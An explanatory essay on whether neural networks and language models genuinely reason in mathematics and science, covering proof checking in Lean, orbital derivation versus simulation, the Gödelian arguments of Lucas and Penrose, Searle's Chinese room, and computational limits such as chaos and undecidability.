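# Can neural networks reason mathematically and scientifically? Arguments, experiments and the limits of computational modelling

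## What counts as reasoning in mathematics and natural science

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends mainly on numerical weights that an automatic procedure adjusts using data, rather than on handwritten rules. The best-known neural networks today are language models, which predict text and which people now use to solve mathematical problems and analyse scientific data. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether such programs reason in the sense that mathematicians and natural scientists use the word. They disagree partly about the programs themselves and partly about what "reasoning" means.

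### Neural networks and language models

The basic unit of a neural network is called a neuron, by loose analogy with the brain. It multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight, adds the products and passes the total through a simple fixed function. These units are arranged in layers, and each layer passes its outputs to the next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how, in a network for images, the first layers may come to respond to edges and the deeper ones to faces. The network develops these responses through training rather than being programmed with them. During training, an algorithm compares the network's output with the desired output, calculates which way to adjust each weight to reduce the error, adjusts them all slightly, and repeats this an enormous number of times.

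A language model works on text cut into short pieces called tokens. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. A program picks one, appends it to the text and runs the network again, repeating these steps to produce sentences and pages. Most current models use a design called the transformer, in which an "attention" mechanism lets the calculation at each position draw on the most relevant parts of the text. Training starts with predicting text. Developers usually then give the model problems with known answers and adjust its weights to make successful attempts more likely.

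A transformer performs a fixed number of layers of arithmetic to produce each token, however hard the question is. Chain of thought, the intermediate text that a model writes before its answer, loosens that limit. To calculate 17 × 24, for example, a model can write 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, then add the two results, which are now part of its input. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, describe this as recording partial state, so that later steps can use earlier results and the number of steps can grow with the difficulty of the problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes significant recent gains, especially in mathematics, coding and science, to "reasoning systems" that use extra computing power on such intermediate steps.

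Tool use adds ordinary software to the model. The model writes a command, the software carries it out, and the result comes back as text. This lets the model search the literature, submit a proof to a checker, or run a calculation in a programming language instead of doing it in its weights. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) sees the important development as the integration of models with tools, in systems that plan, run code, inspect the results and change course, rather than language generation by itself. Tool use complicates the question of what counts as reasoning, because the test then covers both a network and software whose rules people wrote by hand.

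### Proof and law

Mathematicians accept a general claim once someone has proved it by deriving it from axioms and earlier theorems in steps that a reader can check one at a time. Examples are not enough, however many there are. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every n from 0 to 39, but at n = 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. A proof also covers the cases that nobody has tried. For example, the sum of two even numbers is always even because 2a + 2b = 2(a + b), so there is no need to test individual pairs.

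Most published proofs are written in prose, with gaps that an expert can fill and sometimes errors that experts miss. A formal proof fills the gaps and is written in a logical language, so that a program called a proof assistant can check every step. Lean is a widely used proof assistant, and its main library, Mathlib, contains definitions and theorems that new proofs can build on. Wegner explains in a 2026 blog post that the checker applies the rule invoked at each step to the stated premises and compares the result symbol by symbol with the line in the proof. If any line does not match, the proof fails. The checker does not need to understand the mathematics, and the result does not depend on who or what wrote the proof. This matters in practice now that AI systems produce research-level proofs. In Live Science's *Proof by intimidation*, early in 2026, the mathematician Terence Tao warned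 that AI arguments "will always look convincing", whether they are right or wrong. Researchers who spoke to Nature the same year considered translating a proof into Lean safer than asking a language model to review the text.

The claim that planets attract one another cannot be proved from axioms. Claims of this kind, as King notes, rest on physical experiment and observation. Natural scientists also want to explain what they observe, and the usual example is the history of planetary motion. Johannes Kepler worked from Tycho Brahe's records of where the planets had appeared in the sky, and in 1619 he published what became his third law: the square of a planet's period (the time it takes to complete one orbit) is proportional to the cube of the size of its orbit. This law describes the planets' motion very well. In 1687 Isaac Newton showed, as a Kansas State University page recounts, that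 all three of Kepler's laws follow from a single assumption about what governs that motion, a force of gravity that weakens as the square of the distance.

Newton's law gave a cause for the regularity Kepler had found. It also applied to things Kepler had never tabulated, such as comets and, much later, artificial satellites, and it could fail. OpenStax's *Satellites and Kepler's Laws* describes how astronomers used small disturbances in known orbits to predict where further planets and moons would be. It also describes a small deviation in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not explain and Einstein's general relativity eventually did. Newton had allowed for such corrections. His fourth rule of reasoning, in *The Mathematical Principles*, the English translation of his *Principia*, is to treat propositions gathered from phenomena as "accurately or very nearly true" until other phenomena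 make them more accurate or reveal exceptions.

Unlike a proved theorem, a law of nature always remains subject to further evidence. But scientists often use deduction too. Kepler's third law follows from Newton's laws with mathematical certainty, though we need observations to determine how closely the premises hold for real planets.

### One orbit by simulation, derivation and emulation

Suppose someone wants to find the orbital period of a planet whose mass is negligible compared with its star's. The orbit is an ellipse with semi-major axis a, which is half its longest diameter. The strength of the star's pull depends on GM, the product of the gravitational constant G and the star's mass M. Choosing units in which GM = 1 keeps the numbers simple.

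A simulation reproduces the behaviour of a system case by case, usually by advancing its state in small steps. Suppose the planet starts at distance 1 from the star with speed 1, which makes the orbit a circle with a = 1. In Euler's method, the simplest, each step covers a short time Δt. The simulation moves the planet by its velocity times Δt, changes its velocity by the pull of gravity times Δt, and repeats the process from the new position. After one step of 0.01, the planet has moved 0.01 along a straight line, and its distance from the star has grown from 1 to 1.00005. Such errors accumulate, so with steps of 0.01 the first revolution takes about 6.9 units of time. With steps of 0.0001 it takes about 6.29, and still finer steps or a better stepping rule give 6.28. Finding the period for a planet that starts at distance 4 with speed 0.5 requires a new run, which gives about 50.3.

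The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) notes that when a program breaks continuous equations into steps, the original equations are "not, technically speaking, solved", and the output only approximates their solution. The accuracy of the approximation has to be checked. In the American Mathematical Society's *Celestial Mechanics on a Graphing Calculator*, Tony Phillips used Euler's method to compute an orbit starting at distance 2 with speed 0.68. The exact orbit is a closed ellipse, but the calculator's ellipse did not close after 1,000 steps. Doubling the number of steps took twice as long and still left a gap.

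A derivation obtains a result from stated premises by steps that a reader can check, and here it never moves a planet at all. For a circular orbit of radius r, gravity must supply exactly the acceleration that circular motion needs, so GM/r² = v²/r. The speed v is the circumference divided by the period, 2πr/T. Put the second equation into the first and T² = 4π²r³/GM drops out. Ellipses take slightly more work, which the University of Texas' *Kepler's third law* goes through. The line from star to planet sweeps out area at a constant rate, h/2, and in one period it must cover the whole ellipse, whose area is πab, where b is half the shortest diameter. Hence T = 2πab/h. The inverse-square law fixes h² at GMb²/a, the b cancels, and what remains is

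T = 2πa^(3/2)/√(GM).

With GM = 1, this gives periods of 6.28 for a = 1 and 50.3 for a = 4, as the simulation did. It also gives the period of every other orbit, including long thin ellipses, because the period depends only on a, not on the orbit's shape.

The derivation also shows where the power 3/2 comes from. In *Philosophiae Naturalis Principia Mathematica*, Newton proved that the period of a circular orbit varies as the power n of the radius if and only if the force varies inversely as the power 2n − 1. Only an inverse-square force therefore gives n = 3/2. If the force varied inversely with distance, with the constant still equal to 1, a planet at distance 4 would take 25.1 units of time to complete a revolution. If it varied inversely with the cube of distance, the planet would take 100.5. Someone with only the simulation could find these numbers by changing the force and rerunning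 it for each law and orbit, but would have to guess the general relation from the results.

Simulation can still give answers where derivation yields no explicit formula. When several bodies attract one another, there are generally no explicit formulas for their positions, as the American Mathematical Society column points out, and engineers plan spacecraft paths by computing the motion step by step. Even with a single planet, the formula for the period does not give the planet's position on a given day. *Few-Body Problems*, a textbook chapter on simulating planetary motion, uses numerical methods because position as a function of time has no expression in elementary functions.

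An emulator is a neural network that predicts a system's behaviour from data or from simulation output, without solving the system's equations. King counts the emulation of expensive simulations among the established successes of AI in science, and the attraction is speed. The crudest possible emulator of the orbits above is a straight line through the two simulated results. At a = 2 it predicts a period of 20.9, where the true value is 17.8. At a = 9 it predicts 124, where the true value is 170. A network trained on thousands of past orbits with a between 1 and 4 would do far better at 2, and might be right to several decimal places. At 9 it could be right or badly wrong, because countless curves agree closely between 1 and 4 and part company afterwards, and good fit inside the range does not select the correct one. Nor does the network hand its user the equation. It holds a large set of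 weights, from which a person might or might not be able to extract a formula. (Whether a network trained on planetary orbits picks up Newton's law anyway is a matter for experiment, and researchers have tried it.)

A reader can follow the derivation in a few minutes, but nobody follows the roughly 63,000 steps of the finer simulation, even though each obeys a one-line rule. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, called this condition epistemic opacity. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know every element of the process that is relevant to knowing its result. It is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes knowing them all impossible. Humphreys argued that finding an exact solution removes the opacity between the model and its application, as happens with the single planet. Neural networks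 add a difficulty, because a person who checked every multiplication might still have no idea why those weights give good predictions. Beisbart has proposed a definition that fits this case better, on which a method is opaque to the degree that humans find it hard to know and understand why its outcomes arise. An opaque method can still be reliable. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, point to scientific instruments such as microscopes, which people can have good grounds to trust without knowing how they work.

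### Four senses of "genuine" reasoning

A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by striking out the two sixes gets the correct answer, 1/4, by an invalid method. Whether the pupil reasoned depends on what "genuine" reasoning means: reaching a correct result, reaching it by a valid route, having a route that generalises, or understanding. People who argue about neural networks switch between these four criteria, which differ in how far anyone can test them without access to the network's weights.

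A correct result is the easiest criterion to test, by comparing the answer with a known one, running the code, or making the measurement. An unsolved mathematical problem may have no known answer to compare with, so the result has to be judged by the steps that led to it.

A route to an answer is valid when each step follows from what came before, and the pupil's does not meet that standard. Language models, too, can reach a right answer by an invalid route (a lucky guess) or a wrong answer through largely sound work (a near miss). *Towards Generalizable Reasoning* (2026) sorted models' solutions by both answer and route. A symbolic solver or code execution checked the final answers, and human raters, helped by arithmetic checkers, scored the intermediate steps. The schemes that developers use to reward models in training scored lucky guesses about as well as good solutions, and near misses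 about as badly as hopeless ones.

A reader or a proof checker can test whether written steps are valid, but the steps alone do not show whether the model got its answer from them, a property that Nwadike and colleagues call faithfulness. They test for it by changing a step that ought to matter and checking whether the answer changes. In the multiplication above, one would replace 340 with 350 and see whether 408 becomes 418. An answer that stays at 408 suggests that the model did not rely on the written steps, though it may also have noticed the error and corrected it, so the test is not conclusive. Faithfulness does not affect whether a proof is valid, but it matters more to someone who wants to predict how the model will do on the next problem.

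Trying a method on further problems helps show whether it generalises. The pupil's method of striking out shared digits fails on 12/24, where it gives 1/4 instead of 1/2. Testing for generality requires new cases, but it is hard to be sure that they are new. Nwadike and colleagues ask the reader to imagine one model that has seen three school-mathematics questions of a certain type and another that has seen ten thousand. The first may have to work out the next question, while the second may answer from familiarity. If the question or a near copy was in the training data, a model can answer from memory, and outside researchers seldom know what was in that data. Even with new cases, tests can refute a claim that a method always works, but a run of successes cannot prove it. For example, n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n from 0 to 39, but not for n = 40.

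People agree least about reasoning in the sense of understanding. Some use the word for further abilities, such as spotting the flaw in an argument or saying how the period of an orbit would change if gravity fell off as the cube of the distance. Those abilities can be tested by performance, like any other. Others mean something that no level of performance would guarantee. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) compares a language model to a student who has seen many worked solutions and can match a new problem to a familiar format, and concludes that this falls short of understanding. This kind of objection does not depend on the model making mistakes, so a better score would not answer it. Decades before anyone built a language model, philosophers debated whether a machine could have mathematical insight, regardless of what it could calculate.

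## Philosophical arguments about machines and mathematical insight

Two arguments from that debate are still in use. John Lucas, an Oxford philosopher, argued in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961) that a theorem of mathematical logic rules out any machine equal to the human mind. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose developed the case in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). If they are right, people can establish some mathematical truths that no machine can. John Searle argued in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) that a computer running a program only simulates thinking, and that it could give perfect answers without understanding them.

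### Gödel's incompleteness theorem

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of inference in a logical language. Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, published in 1931, applies to any formal system F that meets three conditions. A program must be able to check whether a formula is an axiom and whether a step obeys the rules. F must be able to prove basic facts about adding and multiplying whole numbers. And F must be consistent, which means that it never proves both a statement and its negation. For every such system there is a statement about whole numbers that F can neither prove nor refute. (Gödel's own proof needed slightly more than consistency to show that F cannot refute the statement. J. Barkley Rosser removed the extra assumption in 1936.)

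Wolchover (2026), in *What Do Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems Truly Mean?*, sums up the theorems as proof that mathematics can never have a "theory of everything". But the theorems apply only under certain conditions. Mojżesz Presburger showed in 1929 that arithmetic with addition but no multiplication has a complete set of axioms.

Gödel gave every formula and every proof a code number, so that statements about proofs become statements about whole numbers. He then built a sentence G that amounts to "no number codes a proof of G in the formal system F". If F proved G, some number would code that proof. F would also prove this by calculation, and so would prove the negation of G, making F inconsistent. So if F is consistent, it does not prove G. Since this is what G asserts, G is then true.

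F can itself carry out the reasoning in the previous paragraph, so it can prove the statement "if F is consistent, then G". If F could also prove that it is consistent, it would prove G, which is impossible if F is consistent. This gives Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which states that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

### The argument of Lucas and Penrose

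Stripped of its variations, the argument runs as follows.

1. Suppose a machine could match a human mathematician. Then the arithmetical statements that the mathematician can establish are exactly the theorems of some formal system F.
2. The mathematician's methods lead only to truths, so F is consistent.
3. By Gödel's theorem, F does not prove its Gödel sentence G.
4. The mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true.
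5. So the mathematician can establish something that F does not prove, which contradicts the supposition.

Nothing here depends on which system F is, so no machine will do. The move from machines to formal systems is legitimate, because one can treat all the statements that a program would ever print as the theorems of a system. Penrose's own conclusion was a little more guarded: mathematicians do not find truths by any procedure that they could know to be sound. He inferred that the brain must do something no computer can reproduce, and with the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff he looked for it in a quantum process inside microtubules, the protein filaments in nerve cells. (Physicists have found undecidable questions about idealised physical systems, but nobody has shown that a brain exploits one.)

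Most logicians and philosophers reject the argument, though they disagree about where it goes wrong. They usually dispute the claim that the mathematician can see that G is true. Hilary Putnam pointed out in 1960 that Gödel's reasoning establishes only that G is true *if F is consistent*, and F can prove this conditional too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician has to know that F is consistent. But F is supposed to capture everything the mathematician can establish, so this amounts to knowing that one's own reasoning will never produce a contradiction. Good logicians have been wrong about the consistency of much smaller systems. Gottlob Frege built arithmetic on axioms he took to be laws of logic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to him with a contradiction that followed from them.

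Mathematicians do sometimes recognise truths that a particular formal system cannot prove. One example concerns a sequence that starts with a whole number written in powers of 2, with the exponents in powers of 2 as well. The first step replaces every 2 with a 3 and subtracts 1, the second replaces every 3 with a 4 and subtracts 1, and so on. Starting from 3, the sequence is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Starting from 4, it also reaches 0, but the number of steps has more than 100 million digits. Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that the sequence reaches 0 from every starting number, and in 1982 Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris showed that the standard axioms for whole-number arithmetic are too weak to prove this. Goodstein's proof uses infinite numbers from set theory, which has stronger axioms, and a machine that starts from those axioms can prove the theorem too.

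Paul Benacerraf added in 1967 that a person might be a machine without being able to find out which one. A formal system equivalent to a mathematician's brain would be enormous, and nobody could tell by inspection whether it was consistent. Penrose thought this far-fetched. He argued that natural selection was unlikely to have given our ancestors an unknowable algorithm for advanced mathematics, which was no use to them. That reply looks weaker now than it did in 1994. Today's language models are procedures that prove new theorems. They were produced by automatically adjusting weights, and nobody can certify that they are sound by reading those weights. The comparison is not exact, because their training rewards mathematics directly, whereas evolution did not.

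Penrose also tried to make the argument without separate knowledge that F is consistent. He considered a mathematician who assumes that her reasoning is equivalent to F. Because she trusts her reasoning, she must then trust F and the larger system formed by adding this assumption to F. She therefore accepts the larger system's Gödel sentence, which that system cannot prove. But if the assumption is true, the system can prove everything she concludes from it. Penrose attributed this contradiction to the assumption that she is a machine. David Chalmers replied in 1995 that it comes from her confidence in her own soundness. He showed that a reasoner who is certain of being sound can reach a contradiction whether or not the reasoner is a machine.

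### Mistakes, new axioms and Gödel's own view

Gödel's theorem limits only consistent systems, and both people and many machines make mistakes. Alan Turing made the point in a 1947 lecture: "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent". Penrose answered that human errors do not matter, because mathematicians can correct them, and that only the truths that remain unassailable after correction count. This is a fair idealisation, but it applies equally to a machine that checks its work, and nothing guarantees that the corrected beliefs are consistent in either case.

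Language models fit Turing's description well. A model asserts falsehoods along with truths, so its assertions do not form a consistent system, and Gödel's theorem does not limit them. If people accept only what Lean can verify, every accepted result is a theorem of Lean's logic, so the results will never include that logic's Gödel sentence, assuming the logic is consistent. But a user can extend the logic by adding an axiom in one line, and a model can suggest the axiom.

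In his doctoral thesis, published in 1939, Turing had studied what happens when one keeps adding axioms to a system. He added the statement that the system is consistent, then the statement that the new system is consistent, and so on. After infinitely many rounds, one can pool all the axioms and start again. Turing proved that this process eventually makes it possible to prove every true statement of the form "every whole number passes this test", where the test is a finite calculation. But past the finite rounds there are many ways to specify how the process continues, and choosing one that reaches a given truth can require as much insight as knowing that truth.

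Lucas used the same regress against machines, arguing that however many Gödel sentences the builder adds, the resulting machine has another one that a person can identify. A program can also identify it, at any stage that someone has specified for it. No program can produce correct specifications for all the stages, but there is no evidence that people can either.

Gödel drew a weaker conclusion than Lucas. In a 1951 lecture, he argued that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, even within pure mathematics, or there are problems about whole-number equations that no human proof could ever settle. If human mathematics is consistent and some machine could produce all of it, then the machine's Gödel sentence is true but humans could never prove it. Gödel leaned towards the view that the mind surpasses machines, but he claimed to have shown only that one of the two alternatives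 holds. Lucas and Penrose need a further reason to rule out problems that humans can never solve, and the only reason available is optimism about human reason.

### Why the argument makes no prediction about ordinary open problems

Even if Lucas and Penrose were right, it would not follow that a machine must fail at any particular conjecture mathematicians are working on. A program can list every string of symbols in order of length and run a proof checker on each. If a conjecture has a proof from the standard axioms, the program will find it. The search would take impractically long, but the Gödelian argument is about what machines can do with unlimited time. The argument therefore concerns only truths that people could recognise without a proof from axioms that a machine could also use, and mathematicians do not count a problem as solved without such a proof.

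The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture with consequences for the distribution of prime numbers, has the same logical form as a Gödel sentence. Jeffrey Lagarias showed in 2002 that it is equivalent to the claim that, for every whole number n, the divisors of n add up to no more than H + e^H ln H, where H is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. For n = 12, the divisors add up to 28 and the limit is about 28.3. Since anyone can check a single n by calculation, the hypothesis might have been true for every n and yet unprovable from the standard axioms. But in November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had produced with the company's model Claude. Landymore (2026) reported in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib declared their "full confidence" in it the next day. The proof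 is written in Lean, so the hypothesis is a theorem of Lean's logic, which is only slightly stronger than the usual axioms of set theory.

The usual axioms of mathematics do not settle every question. The best-known example is the continuum hypothesis, which says that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers and smaller than the set of points on a line. Gödel and Paul Cohen together showed that standard set theory can neither refute nor prove it, if set theory is consistent. If people had insight that went beyond axioms, this would be a natural place for it to show, but set theorists have disagreed for decades about which new axioms to adopt.

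The AI proofs of 2026 thus leave the Gödelian argument as it was, but they count against the broader claim Penrose attached to it, that computers lack understanding and that this lack will show in what they do. In *Shadows of the Mind*, he gave a chess position in which White can draw by staying behind a wall of pawns. The chess computer Deep Thought opened the wall to capture a rook, which left it in a losing position. Penrose argued that it did not understand what the wall was for. In May 2026, after an OpenAI model refuted a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson considered the mathematical version of Penrose's claim. In *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance*, Aaronson (2026) wondered whether AI mathematicians would "soon hit a wall" for lack of Penrose and Hameroff's uncomputable ingredient, and noted that everyone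 would find out empirically before long. He also challenged people who expected a ceiling to say what else would cause it, less than six months before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

Penrose's supporters could reply that the limit on machines lies further off, or that it applies only to Gödel sentences. Penrose defends the view that consciousness goes beyond computable physics in FQxI's *Are Quantum & Consciousness Connected?*, a video posted in November 2026, but he offers no such reply there because the conversation took place in 2024, before the Erdős result. After that result, ejhong, a blogger who takes Penrose's idea seriously, asked several AI models what Penrose might still reserve for human understanding, and described their answers in *The Erdos Unit Distance Problem and Penrose "Understanding"*. One model put recognising the truth of Gödel sentences at the top of its list.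 The philosopher Theodor Nenu has argued that a chatbot able to teach Gödel's theorems well under sustained questioning by experts would thereby show a genuine understanding of them, though Searle would have disagreed.

### Simulated storms and simulated calculations

Searle asked his readers to imagine a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The man matches the shapes of the characters against the rules, copies out other characters and passes them back. The rules are so good that the answers read like a native speaker's, but the man understands none of it. Searle argued that a computer likewise handles symbols by their shape, and that however much of this it does, it will not understand what they mean. One common reply is that the whole system of man, rulebook and notes understands Chinese, even though the man does not. Searle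 answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head, and he would still not understand Chinese.

John Searle rejected the idea that a good enough simulation of a mind must be a mind. He argued that a computer simulation of a rainstorm leaves nobody drenched, so there is no reason to expect a simulation of understanding to understand. In their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig point out that simulated addition, unlike a simulated storm, is addition. When a phone imitates a pocket calculator and adds up a restaurant bill, the total is a real total. Addition only requires getting from the right inputs to the right output, which a program can do in any material, whereas a storm requires water and wind, which a program does not produce.

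Searle also answered this in later work, arguing that a calculator adds only relative to us, because nothing in its circuits makes a pattern of voltages mean 408 until people read it that way. Even if he was right, this makes little difference to proofs. The ink in a printed copy of Euclid also means nothing without readers, yet people still accept that the book contains proofs.

The reply works best for proof. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, credits David Hilbert with defining a proof as a sequence of formal statements, each of which is either an axiom or a statement B that follows from two earlier ones, A and "if A then B". This definition places no condition on the author, so a program that merely imitates a mathematician has written a proof if it produces such a sequence. The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, hold that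 a proof must also be intelligible to people and give them insight. Meeting Hilbert's definition does not show that the program reasoned, because the definition applies only to the product, and someone who happened to produce a valid proof by typing at random would not have reasoned at all.

Explanation is a mixed case. Newton's derivation of Kepler's third law would explain the law just as well if a language model had written it. But a valid argument can be a poor explanation. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard on the 17 million lines of Lean code behind the Riemann hypothesis: "we don't even know why the theorem is true". In natural science, an explanation also has to start from true premises about the world, and Searle's remark about storms is right here, because a simulated measurement doesn't measure anything. A model that writes out a plausible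 table of planetary positions has not observed any planets, even if its deductions from the table are sound.

### Reasoning without understanding

Searle's argument was about understanding. William Thurston called clarity and understanding the product of mathematics, in a line that Bessis (2026) uses as an epigraph to *The fall of the theorem economy*. If understanding is a set of abilities, then imitating it well enough is the same as having it. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn's complaint that networks lack systematicity, the ability to recombine what they can already represent, is about such abilities, and experiments can test it. If understanding requires conscious experience, no display of ability will settle whether a machine understands. The neuroscientist Seth (2026), in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, thinks that consciousness is more likely a property of life than of computation.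 Someone can accept that and still think that a machine reasons, provided that reasoning does not require consciousness.

In *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, the philosopher Hendrik Kempt and the computer scientist Alon Lavie (2026) define reasoning as the ability to solve problems or produce new information by one's own intellectual capacity, and argue that it can be "purely behavioral". A model that has learned to imitate thinking aloud from people's worked solutions can try different approaches, detect some of its errors and build on its own text. Kempt and Lavie think this distinguishes it from a "stochastic parrot", which learns nothing from what it has just said. Emily Bender and colleagues gave language models that name in 2021, describing them as stringing words together by probability without regard to meaning.

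Kempt and Lavie do not think the models understand. They describe the models' reasoning as brittle, short on common sense and liable to carry one wrong step through to the answer. But they point out that people also learn many kinds of reasoning by imitation, and often use a working method without grasping the principle behind it. Few people reason like Aristotle or Newton, so it would be odd to require this of machines before saying that they reason.

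Kempt and Lavie devote much of their paper to opponents. Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg argued in 2024 that language models only compute outputs from data, while people reason from causal theories of the world and can therefore rule out claims that the data make look likely. Kempt and Lavie infer from this that such a model cannot perform strict deduction, though they think the critics underrate what models can do. The inference fails for mathematics, because proving a theorem requires no experience of cause and effect, and the models have now written long proofs in which a checker has passed every line. Felin and Holweg's objection has more force in natural science, where the premises themselves are in question. Iris van Rooij and colleagues also argued in 2024 that learning to reproduce human thought from data is computationally intractable. Their claim is about copying human behaviour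 in general, which a machine does not need to do to prove theorems.

Kempt and Lavie's account has two weaknesses. First, the phrase "one's own intellectual capacity" assumes much of what Searle disputed, since he would have asked whether a program has any such capacity of its own. Second, the account relies on the reasoning happening in the written steps. Kempt and Lavie cite experiments by Jacob Pfau and colleagues in which transformers solved certain artificial problems after writing meaningless filler, such as rows of dots, in place of the steps. The transformers solved those problems because of the extra computation, and the filler did not imitate human reasoning.

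By November 2026, the term "stochastic parrots" was being used as a joke. Aaronson (2026) used it ironically in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, and had to add a note for readers who had taken it as an insult to the machines. The joke works against anyone who inferred from the models' lack of understanding that they would never do serious mathematics, but not against those who, like Searle, inferred nothing about performance.

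In *Digital machines can't even simulate simple chaos faithfully*, Highfield (2026) asks why anyone should expect a digital computer to reproduce a mind when it cannot reproduce a simple chaotic process. The problem is real. Suppose we start with 0.1, double it repeatedly, and drop the whole-number part whenever the result reaches 1. The exact sequence is 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 and so on, repeating forever. Ordinary computer arithmetic stores 0.1 with a tiny rounding error, so the sequence reaches 0 after 55 steps and stays there. If thinking depends on continuous quantities in the brain, a digital copy might go astray similarly. A proof would not, because its symbols are discrete and a computer can copy them exactly. The same computer computes the sequence correctly if it uses the fraction 1/10 instead of a rounded value, and it can then prove that the sequence never reaches 0.

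## Limits on computing the behaviour of physical systems

Rounding is only one reason a computer may fail to predict what a physical system will do. A system is chaotic if tiny errors in its starting state grow until the forecast is worthless. It is computationally irreducible if there is no way to find the outcome much faster than by working through every step. A question about a class of systems is undecidable if no single algorithm answers it correctly in every case, even with exact data and unlimited time. An equation can also have a non-computable solution, which no algorithm can calculate to arbitrary accuracy. A system can be subject to one of these limits without the others, though people often confuse them.

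### Chaos in the logistic map

The logistic map takes a number x between 0 and 1, replaces it with 4x(1 − x), and repeats. Starting from 0.1, it gives 0.36, then 0.922, then 0.289, and reaches 0.113 after seven steps. Starting from 0.101, it reaches 0.279 after seven steps, so a difference of 0.001 has grown to about 0.17. On average a small error doubles at each step, so an error of 10⁻¹⁰ makes the forecast useless after about 33 steps, since 2³³ is about 8.6 billion. Measuring the starting point ten times more accurately extends the forecast by only three or four steps.

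Yet the map has an exact formula. Write the starting value as sin²θ. Then 1 − x is cos²θ, and the next value is 4 sin²θ cos²θ, which equals sin²(2θ). Each step doubles the angle, so

x_n = sin²(2ⁿθ).

The formula does not help with forecasting, because it multiplies an error in θ by 2ⁿ, doubling it at each step. Computing the thousandth value would require knowing θ to more than 300 decimal places. The same doubling makes ordinary computer arithmetic inaccurate when it starts from 0.1.

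The formula also helps find cycles and long-run frequencies. If θ is 180°/7, three doublings give θ + 180°, which has the same sin², so the map repeats the values 0.188, 0.611 and 0.950 forever. The angle 180°/(2ᵏ − 1) gives a cycle of length k, for every k from 3 upwards. For almost every starting point, the doubled angles spread evenly in the long run, so the proportion of the sequence's values below 1/4 approaches one third. Someone can prove all this without being able to predict the sequence's value at step 50.

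Chaos limits forecasts made from measurements, whether they come from solving equations or from a learned weather model, but it does not limit what people can prove. Scientists can therefore derive results about a system without being able to predict its behaviour. They can also make predictions from a law that nobody has derived, as they did with Kepler's third law, which gave the periods of planets for 68 years before Newton derived it.

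### Running the steps to learn the outcome

Chaotic systems are unpredictable because of unmeasured digits in their starting values. Wolfram (1985), in *Origins of Randomness in Physical Systems*, argued that a system can also look random without any outside noise, because its own behaviour is so computationally complicated. He suggested that this is the basic origin of turbulence in fluids. His best-known example, Rule 30, is a cellular automaton, a row of black and white cells that all change colour together by a fixed rule. If a cell's left neighbour is white, the cell turns black when it or its right neighbour is black. If the left neighbour is black, the cell turns black only when it and its right neighbour are both white. Starting from a single black cell, the middle cell goes black, black, white, black, black, black, white, white, with no evident pattern.

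Under a similar rule, Rule 90, a cell turns black when exactly one of its neighbours is black. The black cells match the odd numbers in Pascal's triangle, and one can find the colour of any cell in the millionth row from the binary digits of its position, without computing the earlier rows. Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible when it has no such shortcut. The logistic map is chaotic but not irreducible, because its formula gives the value at step n directly.

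It is hard to prove that a particular process is irreducible. Computer scientists have known since the 1960s that some problems have no fast solution, but this result does not establish that Rule 30 or turbulence is one of them. In 2019 Wolfram offered a prize for determining whether computing the nth cell in Rule 30's centre column must take at least about n steps.

The philosopher Mark Bedau used a related idea in 1997 to define weak emergence. He called a large-scale property of a system weakly emergent if it can be derived from the small-scale rules and the starting conditions, but only by simulation. One of his examples comes from John Conway's Game of Life, which is played on a grid of squares. A live square survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead square comes alive if exactly three are. People learned by running the game that one pattern of five live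 squares, the R-pentomino, grows and changes for 1,103 generations before it settles down.

Bedau is right to count the simulation as a derivation. The Game of Life involves no rounding, so a record of the run is a proof in 1,103 easy steps that the pattern settles. It is a poor explanation, because it does not show why the number is 1,103 and does not apply to other patterns. The word "only" in his definition is harder to defend, because once somebody has run the pattern, anyone else can look the answer up. The claim makes better sense for a general method than for one pattern, and whether it holds also depends on the question being asked. *Undecidability in Physics* (Perales-Eceiza, Cubitt and colleagues, 2024) describes work by Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld, who found simpler large-scale descriptions of some cellular automata whose details are undecidable, so the large-scale behaviour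 could still be predictable.

### The halting problem and physical models that compute

Some problems have no general method of solution, even with unlimited time. One is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program, run on a given input, will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case. If such a program, H, existed, one could write another program, D, that takes the text of any program and uses H to determine whether that program would stop if given its own text as input. D would then run forever if H's output was yes and stop if it was no. When run on its own text, D would therefore do the opposite of what H predicted, so H cannot exist.

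If a program eventually stops, we can find that out by running it until it does. But while it is still running, there is no general method for determining whether it will ever stop.

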